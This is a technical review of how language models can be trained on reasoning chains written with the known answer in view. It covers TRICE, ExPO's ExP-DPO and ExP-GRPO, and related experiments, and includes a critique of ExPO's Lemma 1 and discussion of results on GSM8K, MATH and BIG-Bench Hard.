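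In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how far prompting can fall short of the true posterior in a much simpler setting. They sampled a billion short responses from a small model and picked out those with some rare feature, such as a swear word or a Chinese character, to get true posterior samples for comparison. Prompting for the feature took little compute, but the responses stayed far from the posterior, even when the researchers chose among up to 131,072 candidate prompts for a task. Fine-tuning on true samples eventually came closer, but collecting those samples took a lot of compute. They found no method that was accurate and also used little compute. The gap may be different for mathematics, because a correct answer should follow from the reasoning before it, while a swear word can go almost anywhere in a text.

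Masked diffusion models allow a more direct test because they learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so one can write the answer at the end and let the model fill in the reasoning before it. This is still an approximation of conditioning on the answer, since the model has only learned to predict blanks and the sampling method adds distortions. In *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared this method with a STaR-style hint in the prompt, using the same models for both. They took 1,000 GSM8K training questions that the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, had got wrong, and had GPT-4o judge the chains. It accepted 44.1% of the filled-in chains and 37.0% of the hinted ones. For the base model, the figures were 33.9% and 13.5%. How a model receives the answer therefore matters a good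 deal, especially for a model without instruction tuning.

A model that fills in the blanks can still paste in the answer it was given without deriving it. In one problem, a 10-pound bag of flour costs $10, and the model must find the cheapest way to buy 48 pounds. The correct answer is $50, for five bags. The model divided 48 by 10, got four bags, calculated a cost of $40, and then ended with 50, the answer it had been given.

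The filled-in chains were still useful for training. Horvitz and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on one such chain for each of the 7,473 training questions, and its test accuracy rose from 51.2% to 66.1%. Fine-tuning on the human solutions gave 64.6%. The two kinds of data did about equally well, since the 1.5-point difference is only about 20 test problems.

### TRICE: training on chains that approach the posterior

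Phan and colleagues, working at Google, looked for a way to train on posterior samples without relying on a prompt to produce them. TRICE stands for "Tuning Rationales with Independence-Chain Expectation-maximization". It maximizes the average logarithm of the success rate over N training questions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \mu_n=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_c \pi(c\mid q_n)\,s_n(c)$$

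Statisticians call this a marginal likelihood because it sums over every possible value of the hidden variable. STaR approximately maximizes the sum of the success rates rather than the sum of their logarithms, which makes a large difference on hard questions. Since ∇μ = μ∇log μ, where μ is the success rate, STaR's objective gives a question with a 1% success rate one hundredth of the gradient it would have with the logarithm.

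Phan and colleagues count the final answer as part of the chain, so every chain is either correct (s = 1) or incorrect (s = 0). The gradient for one question is then

$$\nabla\log\mu=\sum_c \pi(c\mid q,a^*)\,\nabla\log\pi(c\mid q)$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on chains sampled from the exact posterior, so imitating such chains increases the logarithm of the success rate. This is the strongest theoretical reason for training on explanations of known answers, but it applies only to the extent that the explanations resemble posterior samples.

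TRICE approaches the posterior gradually, with a memory that holds one chain for each training question.

1. Before training, a model writes a first chain for every question. Its prompt may include the answer.
2. At each training step, the current policy writes one new chain for each question in a batch, seeing only the question.
3. If the new chain is correct, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored chain stays.
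4. The training step raises the probability of the stored chains that are correct, and skips questions that have no correct chain yet.

Step 3 comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a difficult distribution by repeatedly proposing a change and accepting or rejecting it. For chains that only sometimes lead to the correct answer, the general rule is to accept a new chain with probability s(new)/s(old), or always if that ratio exceeds 1. The three-chain example shows why this works. When the memory holds chain C, the policy proposes B with probability 0.09 and the proposal is accepted one time in nine, so the memory switches to B with probability 0.01. When the memory holds B, the policy proposes C with probability 0.01 and the proposal is always accepted. Switches are equally likely in both directions, so in the long run the memory holds B and C half the time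 each, which matches the posterior.

The memory provides a positive sample for a hard question even at steps where the new attempt fails. But stored chains go out of date, because the policy keeps changing and a question with success rate μ gets a correct replacement only once every 1/μ visits on average. The GSM8K run visited each question about 86 times, so a question whose success rate stayed at 1% would get less than one replacement on average.

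Phan and colleagues also reduced the noise in the training signal. The gradient ∇log π(c | q) averages to zero over chains sampled from the policy, because their probabilities sum to one. Subtracting a multiple β of the new chain's gradient therefore doesn't change the average result. TRICE sets β to an estimate of the policy's success rate, taken from the other questions in the batch. If β is 0.9, a correct new chain gets a coefficient of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the new chain is wrong, the stored chain gets 1 and the wrong one gets −0.9, so training also makes wrong chains less likely. The noise falls toward zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

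### What the answer-aware chains contributed

TRICE can show the model the answer only in step 1, when it fills the memory. For BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks in logic, language and counting, Phan and colleagues used a prompt that stated the answer before asking for step-by-step reasoning. They tried the same on GSM8K, but training was slower and the results were worse. They suspected that seeing the answer encouraged untrustworthy explanations, so TRICE's results in mathematics use only chains written without it.

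They had also tried training a separate answer-aware model, called a guide, to imitate the posterior. The method corrects for the guide's errors by weighting each correct chain by π(c | q)/r(c), its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the guide. This weight is a product of per-token ratios, most of which are slightly below 1, so short chains tend to get the largest weights. The guide and the policy wrote shorter and shorter chains until the chains were empty.

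With careful tuning, the chains sometimes kept their length, but the guide then wrote almost exactly what the policy would have written, mistakes included, and put the correct answer at the end. In a problem about renovating a house, it calculated a profit of −$10,000 and then gave the answer as 70,000. In one run, the guide's text up to the final answer diverged from the policy's by only 0.61 nats on average, while the final answer diverged by 42.5 nats. A divergence that large corresponds to an event the policy would produce less than once in a billion billion attempts. Sampling from the exact posterior would almost never produce such a chain. Lin and colleagues returned to training the answer-conditioned distribution in 2025, with a lower bound on log μ as the objective.

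### TRICE against STaR and human solutions

The experiments used the mid-sized version of PaLM 2, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a sequence of vectors placed before the question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | GSM8K | GSM8K, majority vote of 40 | BIG-Bench Hard |
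| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers alone | 19.4 | – | 70.4 |
| Human solutions | 58.6 | 73.8 | – |
| STaR, with hints | 53.5 | 60.1 | 62.0 |
| Correct chains among four unaided attempts | 77.9 | 87.0 | 64.6 |
| TRICE without noise reduction | 72.8 | 81.5 | 67.8 |
| TRICE | 74.7 | 82.3 | 72.8 |

TRICE beat STaR by 21 points on GSM8K and 11 on BIG-Bench Hard. Phan and colleagues attribute this partly to memorization. STaR trains for many steps on the same chains and then reproduces them in the next round, so it has little new to learn from. The problem was worst on BIG-Bench Hard, where most tasks had only 150 training examples. STaR also ended up with a valid chain for only 80% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 99% for TRICE.

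The fourth row of the table is harder to reconcile with the case for TRICE. The method in that row samples four unaided chains per question, trains on the correct ones and keeps no memory, yet it scored 3 points higher than TRICE on GSM8K. Like TRICE, it trains on exact posterior samples, whenever it finds any. A memory adds little if the policy often succeeds within four attempts. The memory seems to have been more useful on BIG-Bench Hard, where TRICE scored 8 points higher.

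The most surprising result is that TRICE scored 16 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on human solutions, without using any itself. Phan and colleagues suggest that a model fine-tuned on human text mostly learns style, because specifying how someone words an argument takes far more information than specifying the argument. The model also overfitted to the human solutions, so they had to stop that run after 1,000 steps, compared with 5,000 for TRICE. The size of the gap may depend on their use of prompt tuning, which can change a model much less than full fine-tuning can.

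Human-written examples did help training get started on some tasks. On multi-step arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task, TRICE scored 2% when its initial prompt used chains the model had written itself, and 59% when it used three written by people. The chains in the memory, which were generated with the correct answer given, did not make up for the poor start.

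## July 2025: The case that self-explanations are better positives than expert solutions

Phan and colleagues had found that a model learned more from its own correct chains than from human solutions, and they suspected that it was mostly picking up the style of the human ones. In July 2025, Zhou and colleagues published a general argument for why a model might learn more from its own chains. Their method, ExPO (Self-Explanation Policy Optimization), uses answer-conditioned chains, which they call self-explanations, as positive samples in DPO and GRPO. They presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. They had independently come up with the idea of showing the model the answer, and noticed the resemblance to STaR only afterwards. ExPO adds to STaR a theory of which positive samples are worth training on.

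The theory compares samples by two properties. One sample is more "in-distribution" than another if the policy, seeing only the question, gives it a higher probability. A sample has a "positive learning signal" relative to another if its chain makes the correct answer more probable, so that s(c₁) > s(c₂). An expert chain leads reliably to the correct answer but the policy is unlikely to write it, while the policy's own failed attempt is likely but leads to the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues concede that a self-explanation is no more in-distribution than the failed attempt and has no stronger a learning signal than the expert chain, but they claim that it does well enough on both properties to teach the policy more than either.

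### Why a likely solution might teach more

Let J be the probability that the policy correctly answers a question drawn from the dataset, where question q has probability p(q). Suppose training takes one step on a single response ȳ to a question q̄. The step moves the parameters by αg, where α is the learning rate and g = w∇log π(ȳ | q̄). The coefficient w is positive for a positive sample. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the change in J:

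$$\Delta J\approx\alpha\,\nabla J\cdot g$$

∇J is the policy gradient from the analysis of STaR, an average of ∇log π(y | q) over all the correct responses the policy might write. Multiplying it by g gives one product for every question and response. Zhou and colleagues separate the product of the training sample with itself from all the others:

$$\nabla J\cdot g=\underbrace{w\,p(\bar q)\,\pi(\bar y\mid\bar q)\,\|\nabla\log\pi(\bar y\mid\bar q)\|^2\,r(\bar q,\bar y)}_{T_1}+\underbrace{w\!\!\sum_{(q,y)\neq(\bar q,\bar y)}\!\!p(q)\,\pi(y\mid q)\,r(q,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(\bar y\mid\bar q)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y\mid q)}_{T_2}$$

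Here r is the outcome reward. T₁ is the gain from making this exact response more probable. T₂ is the combined side effect of the step on all other correct responses, both to this question and to all other questions.

Zhou and colleagues argue that T₂ is negligible because the gradients have billions of components, and two vectors in so many dimensions are usually close to orthogonal unless something makes them similar. The remaining term, T₁, is proportional to π(ȳ | q̄), so training on a response that the policy would almost never write improves J very little.

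Lemma 1 is meant to support the step from "usually close to orthogonal" to "negligible". It replaces the language model with a finite list of responses, each with a score z_j (a logit), and sets π_j = exp(z_j)/Σ exp(z_l). It assumes that the gradients of the scores are orthogonal and all have the same squared length C. The product of two different responses' gradients is then

$$\nabla\log\pi_j\cdot\nabla\log\pi_k=C\Big(\sum_l\pi_l^2-\pi_j-\pi_k\Big)$$

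Zhou and colleagues differentiate this with respect to π_j and get C(2π_j − 1), which is negative when π_j is below 1/2. They conclude that the cross terms become negligible for unlikely samples.

### What is wrong with Lemma 1

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the derivative has the wrong sign. If the product falls as π_j rises, a less likely sample has a larger cross product. As π_j goes to zero, the product approaches C(Σπ_l² − π_k) rather than zero. The sum is now over the other responses, and this limit is large whenever one response dominates.

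Suppose the policy gives 99% of its probability to one wrong response, 0.9% to a correct response and 0.1% to another correct one. The table shows the gain in J from a small step on each correct response, in units of αwC.

| | Step on the 0.9% response | Step on the 0.1% response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T₁, the response itself | 0.0177 | 0.0020 |
| T₂, side effects | 0.0010 | 0.0087 |
| Total | 0.0186 | 0.0107 |

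The more common correct response is worth less than twice as much as the rarer one, even though its T₁ is nine times as large, because four fifths of the rarer one's benefit comes through T₂. A step on either correct response lowers the probability of the dominant wrong one, and some of that probability goes to the other correct response. This holds under the lemma's own assumptions. If the policy spread its probability evenly over very many responses, T₁ would dominate, as Zhou and colleagues say, but a policy that keeps making the same mistake is closer to the example in the table.

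The proof also varies π_j while holding the other probabilities fixed, even though all the probabilities must sum to one. If the others shrink in proportion as π_j grows, the turning point is not always 1/2. For two rare responses alongside a dominant third, it is close to 3/4. This mistake matters less, because when π_j is small, the product still falls as π_j rises.

Orthogonality is the more doubtful assumption for a real model, where every response uses the same weights and many share whole phrases. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), including *ExPO* co-author Liu Leqi, had already studied such products in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. They trained GPT-2 to prefer sentences such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" to the same sentence with "negative". The gradients for the words "positive" and "negative" had a product below zero. The gradients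 for the words the two sentences share were much more alike, and some pointed in almost the same direction. In general, the more tokens two responses share, the larger the product of their gradients.

Worked solutions are also so long that T₁ can't account for much. At an average of 0.3 nats per token, a 300-token solution has a probability of e⁻⁹⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁹. If T₁ were the main effect, training on any single solution, even one the policy had just written, would do nothing noticeable. T₁ is also zero for a wrong response, so it gives no reason to train on negative samples. And it is zero for every question outside the training set, so whatever a model gains on a test comes entirely from T₂.

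A better argument for likely samples starts from T₂. A gradient step on a sample helps when the sample's gradient points the same way as the gradients of correct solutions the policy might plausibly write, to this question or others. Text in the model's own style presumably has more in common with those solutions than text in an expert's shorthand. This is plausible and fits Phan and colleagues' results, but nobody has proved it. By the same argument, the model could still learn a lot from an unlikely text if the text's method carries over to other problems.

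### Unlikely tokens and the size of the step

Another factor in T₁, the squared length of the gradient, makes T₁ smaller for likely samples. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) found that the length of a single token's gradient is roughly proportional to one minus its probability, so a token the model was certain to write has almost no gradient.

Under the assumptions of Lemma 1, if the model chooses between one right and one wrong token, the improvement from a training step on the right token is proportional to π(1 − π)², where π is the model's probability of choosing it. This expression peaks at 0.148 when π = 1/3. At π = 90% it is 0.0090, slightly less than the 0.0098 at π = 1%. So even in the simplest case, the most useful token to train on is one that already has substantial probability but is still less likely than the alternative.

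Measurements on real models also show that unlikely tokens have large effects, contrary to the idea that unlikely text barely moves the model. In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), the gradient from tokens with a probability below 0.2 was about four times as long as the full gradient and pointed only 28° away from it. The gradient from tokens above 0.8 was half as long as the full gradient. A large gradient isn't necessarily useful, though, and the same analysis describes the signal from rare tokens as potentially unstable.

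### Which of two chains to make more likely

The case for the second property is simpler. If c₁ leads to the correct answer more often than c₂, moving probability from c₂ to c₁ raises the success rate μ. The property is useful when every attempt has failed, because two chains that both ended in a wrong answer can still be compared by how likely they are to lead to the correct one.

However, training rarely moves probability from one chain straight to another. Raising c₁ by itself takes probability from all the other chains, including better ones. If each chain has its own independent logit, raising the logit of c by a small amount δ changes μ by about

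$$\delta\,\pi(c\mid q)\,\big(s(c)-\mu\big)$$

so the chain has to beat the average, and beating one competitor isn't enough. Suppose a policy writes chain X half the time and succeeds after it 60% of the time. It writes Y 30% of the time and never succeeds, and it writes Z 20% of the time and succeeds one time in ten. Its success rate is 32%. Z has a positive learning signal relative to Y. But if supervised fine-tuning doubles the probability of Z and the others shrink in proportion, the success rate drops to 26.5%. It rises to 34% only if all the extra probability comes from Y.

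A paired method such as DPO is closer to that second case, since it pushes Y down while pushing Z up. To first order, it helps if π(c₁ | q)(s(c₁) − μ) is greater than π(c₂ | q)(s(c₂) − μ). This condition holds here, but it can fail when the preferred chain is common and slightly worse than average, and the rejected chain is rare and much worse.

The problem nearly disappears on the questions ExPO is mainly meant for, because μ is close to zero there and almost any chain that sometimes leads to the right answer is above average. It matters more on a training set with many easy questions, where it would help to compare each chain's success probability with an estimate of μ.

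### How likely text can teach anything new

Zhou and colleagues set out to help a model "explore new reasoning trajectories beyond its current output distribution", yet they recommend samples that the policy is already likely to write. These aims are in some tension, and part of their answer is that "likely" is relative. They want a sample whose probability is well above zero and not too far below that of the policy's most likely response.

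They also argue that reinforcement learning isn't good at teaching new knowledge and instead shapes what the base model already does. Its objective only requires good responses to become more likely than bad ones, and the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning maximizes the probability of the target text, so they consider it better suited to memorizing new facts. They conclude that if a model can't write better reasoning even when given the answer, the problem is probably too hard for reward-driven training to help much, at least efficiently. This limit is sensible, but it makes the claim more modest, since the method should then work on problems the model can almost solve but not on those that need an idea it lacks.

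Even so, "almost" can include a wide range of cases, because a solution can be very rare even when each step in it is ordinary. Suppose a problem requires ten choices, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It gets all ten right about 6 times in a million. If training raises each probability to 60%, the solution appears about 6 times in a thousand, which is 1,024 times as often. In this example, training only makes the model more likely to make choices it already made some of the time. Seeing the answer could help it make all ten right choices in a single attempt, which gives the trainer a chain to start from.

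One-step analysis also understates how fast a rare response can grow. Raising a response's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by 2.7. Starting from a probability of 0.1%, the first such increase adds less than 0.2 percentage points, but after seven the probability is 52%. He and colleagues add that J measures success at a single attempt, so rare solutions contribute little to it. If training makes a solution 20% more likely, from 1 in 512 to 1.2 in 512, J hardly changes, but the chance of finding the solution in 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%. They also say the GRPO objective doesn't favour likely solutions, since it rewards a given relative increase in probability equally for every correct sample, and they attribute the bias they found toward likely proofs to the optimizer.

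The most direct test of whether likely text teaches best comes from Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They had 11 reasoning models write solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, and fine-tuned five base models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on each set. Before training, they computed the average surprisal of each set, meaning the negative log-probability per token under the model about to learn from it. Lower surprisal predicted better results only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.49 in absolute value. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

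| Solutions written by | Average surprisal | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6% |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 47.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 42.7% |

The most surprising solutions were the least useful for training, as Zhou and colleagues would expect, but the least surprising ones weren't the most useful. Yang and colleagues predicted usefulness much better, with a correlation of 0.86, by dividing the average rank of a solution's tokens by their average surprisal. A token has rank 1 if the model considers it most likely, rank 2 if second most likely, and so on. The best solutions used tokens that had a low probability but still ranked near the top, like the 30% choices in the example above.

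They then used these measures to pick one of 33 solutions for each problem. Averaged over the five models, picking at random gave 44.0% accuracy, picking the least surprising solution gave 45.1%, and picking by their ratio gave 51.3%. So being in-distribution seems to be only part of what makes a solution good to train on. But other models wrote all the solutions, and the training was purely supervised, so the experiment didn't test self-explanations or reinforcement learning.

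### How likely self-explanations are

Zhou and colleagues checked both properties on test questions with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model tuned to follow instructions. Its self-explanations had a significantly lower negative log-likelihood than expert chains, meaning the model assigned them higher probability.

One would expect this, because the model reads the same question and has the same habits of phrasing with or without the answer. Much of a solution, such as restating the facts, defining a term or multiplying two numbers, doesn't depend on the answer. Once the model has written a few lines, they also strongly influence the next one. The answer only needs to change the text at the few points where the model would otherwise go wrong.

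However, a text can be less surprising to the policy than an expert's chain and still be one that the policy wouldn't write by itself. Researchers usually compare texts of different lengths by their average surprisal per token, which can hide a single token that the policy would almost never choose. If 299 tokens of a 300-token chain each have a surprisal of 0.2 nats and one has 20, the average is 0.27 nats, which looks ordinary. But the policy would choose that one token about twice in a billion attempts, and it may be exactly where the chain relies on the answer. The guide model that Phan and colleagues trained failed in this way at its final answer.

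Average surprisal per token also favours wordy text. Suppose an expert solution has 30 tokens at 1 nat each, and a self-explanation has 150 tokens at 0.3 nats each. The self-explanation has the lower average, but its total surprisal is 45 nats, compared with 30 for the expert solution, so the expert solution is about 3 million times more probable as a whole text. Zhou and colleagues define the in-distribution property by the probability of the whole text, so the expert solution is the better sample by their definition.

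Comparing self-explanations with chains the policy writes without seeing the answer would be more informative. Lee and colleagues did part of this comparison a year later. When the prompt gave Qwen3-8B the answer and asked for reasoning that reached it, the model stated the final answer in the first fifth of its reasoning in 47.4% of chains, compared with 26.6% when it saw only the question.

### How good the steps are

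To test the second property, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare each self-explanation with a chain of thought generated for the same question without seeing the answer, and to pick the one with more correct steps. GPT-4o consistently favoured the self-explanations.

This is only indirect evidence that seeing the answer improves the reasoning. Self-explanations tend to be more detailed, and a longer text has more chances to contain correct steps. Counting correct steps also doesn't penalize wrong ones, and an unaided attempt by a 3-billion-parameter model is a weak baseline. When Horvitz and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether hinted chains were acceptable, not just better than an alternative, most failed, although those chains came from a different kind of model. The definition also uses the probability of the correct answer after the chain, not the number of correct steps.

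### Red cards and factorials

The appendix to *ExPO* prints a MATH problem with both kinds of chain in full. A box holds six cards. Three are black on both sides, one is black on one side and red on the other, and two are red on both sides. You draw a card at random, look at a random side, and see red. What is the probability that the other side is red too?

There are five red sides, and each is equally likely to be the one you see. Four of them belong to the two cards that are red on both sides, so the answer is 4/5.

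Without the answer, the model correctly counts five red sides. It then leaves out the mixed card when counting all the sides in the box and gets 10 instead of 12, but it never uses that number. Its final answer is wrong because it assigns all five red sides to the cards that are red on both sides, which gives 5/5, or 1.

Given the answer, the model again counts the red sides correctly. It then treats the box as having only six sides, five of them red, apparently confusing cards with sides, and concludes that the probability of seeing red is 5/6 instead of 5/12. It drops this reasoning, notes that four of the five red sides belong to cards that are red on both sides, and answers 4/5. Finally, it explains the answer a second time and makes another mistake, saying that the side you see could come from "4 different cards, each with 2 red sides", when there are only two such cards.

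This example shows both why the method could work and what could go wrong. The explanation gets the decisive step right, at the very point where the unaided attempt failed, and the two begin almost identically. Zhou and colleagues think that such small differences help the model find out where it needs to change. With DPO, similarity can also be a drawback. Yuan and colleagues showed that a DPO step changes the log-probability of the preferred text in proportion to

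$$\|\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid q)\|^2-\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid q)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid q)$$

Shared wording makes the second term larger, so the preferred response can become less likely even as its likelihood relative to the rejected response rises. In the GPT-2 experiment, the preferred response became more likely when both responses were single words. It became less likely when both ended in the same phrase, and the drop was larger when that phrase was longer.

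The false statements about the cards are a problem for any training method. Zhou and colleagues mark both main steps as correct in an excerpt from this explanation, although the full text of the second contains the claim about six sides. The property they call a positive learning signal doesn't rule out the mistake either, because the correct answer is very probable after this chain. The mistake is harmless here because the answer doesn't depend on the 5/6. If the question had asked for the probability of seeing a red side, the same sentence would have led to a wrong answer, and training makes that sentence more likely.

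Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that self-explanations can be imperfect, but give two reasons why this needn't ruin the model. Reinforcement learning continues alongside imitation, so the policy keeps trying variations and gets rewarded for the ones that work. A trainer could also reduce the weight on self-explanations as training goes on. Both should help with mistakes that lead to wrong answers, but neither does much to correct a false statement in a chain that ends correctly, because that chain still gets an outcome reward of 1.

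Their other, much easier problem is to compute 9!/8! without a calculator. The expert solution is a single line that writes both factorials as products and gives the answer, 9. The self-explanation first defines n! as the product of all positive integers up to n, then uses this to derive 9! = 9 × 8! and cancels the 8!. Zhou and colleagues consider the self-explanation a better training sample because it starts from the principle and takes one step at a time.

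Both solutions are correct and use the same idea, so they differ mainly in detail. A model trained on the expert's line must go directly from two long products to the result, while the longer solution justifies that step with an identity that would also simplify 100!/99!. But even a small model can probably work out 9!/8! unaided. The choice is harder for a problem like the card problem, where the model's explanation uses familiar language but contains false statements, while an expert's solution would be sound.

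## July 2025: Self-explanations tested in preference and reinforcement learning

The card problem doesn't settle whether familiar wording is worth a few false statements. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, using either self-explanations or the datasets' expert solutions. They added self-explanations to two standard methods and called the results ExP-DPO and ExP-GRPO. Models trained on self-explanations did better in all but one of the comparisons in their tables, often by a wide margin. However, the starting models scored far lower in these experiments than in their developers' own tests, which casts doubt on the most ambitious claims.

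### Self-explanations as the preferred text in DPO

In ExP-DPO, Zhou and colleagues give the policy a question and its correct answer a\*, and the policy writes an explanation. The preferred text is this explanation joined to the correct answer. The rejected text is a chain of thought and answer that the policy writes from the question alone. During training, the prompt contains only the question.

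In the offline version, the initial policy writes all the pairs before training starts. Zhou and colleagues found that this works well at first but becomes less effective as the policy changes, because the old explanations become less like what it would write. In the online version, the policy writes new pairs after each large batch of training, so both texts in each pair stay close to what it would currently write.

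Zhou and colleagues' objective draws the rejected text from all the policy's unaided attempts. They describe no step that removes the correct ones, although they think of the rejected text as a failed attempt. On GSM8K, where small instruction-tuned models solve most problems, many pairs would then contain a correct explanation and a rejected solution that is equally correct, and training would make that solution less likely.

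### Why the loss can be low when the model has learned little

When Zhou and colleagues used expert chains as the preferred texts in offline DPO, the loss quickly fell close to zero, but the model improved little. They call this a "deceptively low loss".

For example, suppose an expert solution has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −300, β is 0.1, and the rejected chain's probability doesn't change. The loss starts at log 2, about 0.69. If training raises the expert solution's log-probability to −270, the gap in the DPO formula becomes 0.1 × 30 = 3, and the loss drops to log(1 + e⁻³), about 0.05. The solution is now about ten trillion times as probable as before, but its probability is still only about 1 in 10¹¹⁷, so the model will never write it. The probability of a typical token in the solution has risen from 22% to 26%.

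Training on this pair has also nearly stopped, because DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by a weight that shrinks as the gap grows. The weight falls from σ(0) = 0.5 at the start to σ(−3) ≈ 0.047 when the gap reaches 3, less than a tenth of its original value.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the effect to the expert chain's low starting probability. This can't be the whole explanation, because the loss compares each text with its own probability under the reference model. Any preferred text that gains 30 nats lowers the loss by the same amount, wherever it started. But an improbable text can gain 30 nats much more easily. The expert solution in the example needs to lose only a tenth of its surprisal, while a self-explanation that starts at a log-probability of −90 would have to lose a third. The expert's style also differs from the model's throughout, so a general shift toward terse writing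 could separate the two texts without the model learning any mathematics.

Zhou and colleagues plotted both kinds of training for Llama 3.2 3B on MATH. With self-explanations, the loss fell more gradually and the model solved more problems. So a lower loss on one set of pairs doesn't mean the model has learned more from it than from another set.

### Results with DPO

The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, which Zhou and colleagues report as pass@4, for two models tuned to follow instructions.

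| | Offline, self-explanations | Offline, expert chains | Online, self-explanations | Online, expert chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 45.7 | 38.7 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 71.2 | 63.7 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MATH | 54.3 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 80.1 | 69.6 | 85.4 | 76.3 |

Self-explanations scored higher than expert chains in seven of the eight comparisons, by 7 to 11 points. In the online Llama run on MATH, expert chains scored 3.4 points higher. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless write that self-explanations "consistently outperformed" expert chains both offline and online. They may have swapped the two scores from the Llama run by mistake, but the appendix lists them in the same order.

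The offline runs fit the theory that a model learns more from text it is likely to write, but the gains from going online fit it less well. Zhou and colleagues credit these gains to fresh explanations that stay close to what the policy would write. But an expert chain stays the same however often the pairs are remade, and the runs with expert chains gained more from going online, 9.5 points on average compared with about 6.5 for self-explanations. Without the Llama runs on MATH, the gains are about equal, at 7.7 and 7.2 points. Fresh rejected chains could explain why both kinds of run improved, since both would have had them. Any other difference between the offline and online runs, such as the amount of training, could also explain it.

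The table also has no row for the models before training, so it shows which kind of preferred text worked better but not how much either helped.

### Adding self-explanations to GRPO

ExP-GRPO adds a term that gives the policy something to learn even when every solution in a group is wrong:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{ExP\text{-}GRPO}}=\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+\beta\,\log\pi(\tilde c,a^*\mid q)$$

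Here c̃ is the self-explanation, and β is 0.04 in all the reported runs and unrelated to the β in DPO. The new term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the explanation followed by the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues say that the combined objective also makes the policy's own failed chains less likely, but those chains get a negative coefficient only when some solutions in the group succeed. When every solution is wrong, the step only trains the policy to imitate the explanation.

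The strength of the new term is unclear from the printed objective, which uses the log-probability of the whole explanation but divides each solution's contribution to the GRPO part by its length and by the group size. Suppose one solution in a group of eight is correct and has 300 tokens. Its advantage is 2.65, so the gradient of its log-probability has a coefficient of 2.65/(8 × 300), or about 0.0011. The explanation's coefficient is 0.04, 36 times as large. If the code instead averages over the explanation's tokens, as supervised fine-tuning code usually does, a 300-token explanation gets a coefficient of 0.04/300, or about 0.00013, which is only about an eighth of the correct solution's. Reproducing the method would require knowing which version Zhou and colleagues ran.

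The printed ExP-GRPO objective also has no Kullback–Leibler penalty, which Zhou and colleagues say makes plain GRPO regress on hard questions. If they used the penalty in their plain GRPO runs but not in their ExP-GRPO runs, part of the difference between them is due to the penalty rather than the explanations.

A third uncertainty is when the policy writes the explanations. The formula samples them from the current policy, but the text refers to "the initially generated" explanation. Zhou and colleagues also released the explanations for ExP-GRPO as a dataset, which suggests that they generated them once. By their own argument about offline DPO, a fixed set of explanations matches the policy less closely as training goes on. This would matter less at a small β, where the explanations mainly have to get the policy to its first successes.

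The paper doesn't mention checking whether an explanation leads to the answer the model was given. The objective attaches a\* to the explanation either way, so if an explanation derives 40 and the correct answer is 50, the training text contains a derivation of 40 followed by the answer 50. STaR's filter catches such a chain if the model ends with 40, but not if it switches to 50 at the end.

A simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests how much such a check can matter. The policy had to make a short series of decisions before answering, and some of the worked rationales guiding it contained errors. Plain GRPO reached 99.1% on easy problems and 0.0% on hard ones. The proposed method trains on a guided solution only if it is correct and better than the unguided attempts. Without this reward check, the policy also learned from wrong guided solutions and did about as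 badly as one trained directly on the flawed rationales. A correct final answer is a more reliable guide than those rationales, so omitting the check should do less damage in ExP-GRPO.

Zhou and colleagues chose β by training for one epoch on the MATH training set with values from 0 to 0.5, and 0.04 worked best. With 0.5, the results got worse, probably because the policy relied too much on imperfect explanations. With 0.01, the policy learned more slowly, and with 0, which is plain GRPO, it lacked the early boost from the explanations. The main runs lasted three epochs, so a one-epoch test favours a setting that learns fast over one that ends up better.

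### Results by difficulty

The most striking results come from splitting the MATH test set by difficulty. The starting model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of problems | 437 | 894 | 1,131 | 1,214 | 1,324 |
| ExP-GRPO, pass@4 | 96% | 91% | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| GRPO with expert chains, pass@4 | 95% | 89% | 83% | 65% | 12% |
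| Plain GRPO, pass@4 | 91% | 84% | 77% | 39% | 2% |
| Starting model, pass@64 | 97% | 88% | 75% | 32% | 4% |
| Starting model, pass@128 | 97% | 93% | 80% | 42% | 9% |

"GRPO with expert chains" adds the same kind of supervised term but uses the dataset's solutions. The three methods perform similarly on the easy levels but very differently on the hard ones, which would make sense if the extra term matters most where the policy rarely succeeds on its own.

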